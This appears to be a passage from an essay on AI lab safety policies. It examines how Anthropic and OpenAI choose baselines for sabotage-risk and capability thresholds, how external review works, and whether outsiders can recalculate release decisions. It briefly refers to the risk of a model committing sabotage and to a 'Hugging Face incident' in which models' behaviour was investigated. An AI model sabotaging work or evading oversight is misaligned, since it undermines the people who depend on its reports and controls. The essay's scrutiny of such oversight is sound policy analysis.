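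Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Because that baseline is fixed, Anthropic can't avoid the promise by improving its models in small steps.

The threshold itself had a less stable baseline. Entry-level researchers now do much of their work with AI, which leaves them largely with the tasks it can't do. Opus 4.6 might have been able to automate nearly all of the job as it was in 2023, but it might fall well short of automating the job as it is in 2026, and each new model would change the job again. The short description of the threshold in Anthropic's policy doesn't specify a year.

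Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a much higher one, based mainly on doubling the pace of AI progress from its 2018–2024 baseline. A company could automate its most junior research jobs without doubling the pace of the whole field, so Opus 4.6 could have been far from the new threshold on the same evidence that put it close to the old one.

The same revision introduced Risk Reports, which are meant to "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Anthropic must publish these regularly, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. So the choice of baseline no longer determines whether the public gets an assessment, as it could with Opus 4.6. It still affects the reports' contents, because Anthropic may use marginal risk to help justify going ahead.

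Outside review became somewhat more independent in April, when the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic also now needs the trust's approval for the reviewers it selects. That is a useful check, because a company that chooses its own reviewers can pick people who share its assumptions about the baseline. However, not every report is guaranteed an external review.

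### Which judgements can a reader redo?

The trial behind the Opus 4 decision is the easiest to recalculate with a different baseline. Anthropic published the groups' average scores, a measure of the spread and the ratios it considered acceptable or dangerous. A reader can replace the internet-only group with the Sonnet 4 group, recalculate the ratio and see how close the result was to the limit. But the trial was only part of the evidence, and Anthropic gave no formula for combining it with the rest, so a reader can't derive the decision from the trial result.

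OpenAI published far more about Astra, including many results with and without safeguards. A reader can compare Astra with Sol or with a rival, as above, and reach a different view of how much Astra added. The Critical rating is harder to redo, because OpenAI sets a threshold score for biology but not for cybersecurity. The release decision is harder still, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership relied on a fuller Safeguards Report that the company keeps private, partly to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the methods of attack, but OpenAI could still publish an estimate of the remaining risk.

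The determination on Opus 4.6 is the hardest to recalculate because it relied partly on subjective assessments. Another expert could disagree about how much of a junior researcher's job the model could do, and there would be no obvious way to settle the disagreement.

OpenAI published a dated account of what its models did in the Hugging Face incident, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. For Astra's release, outsiders tested particular abilities and safeguards, but OpenAI alone decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable.
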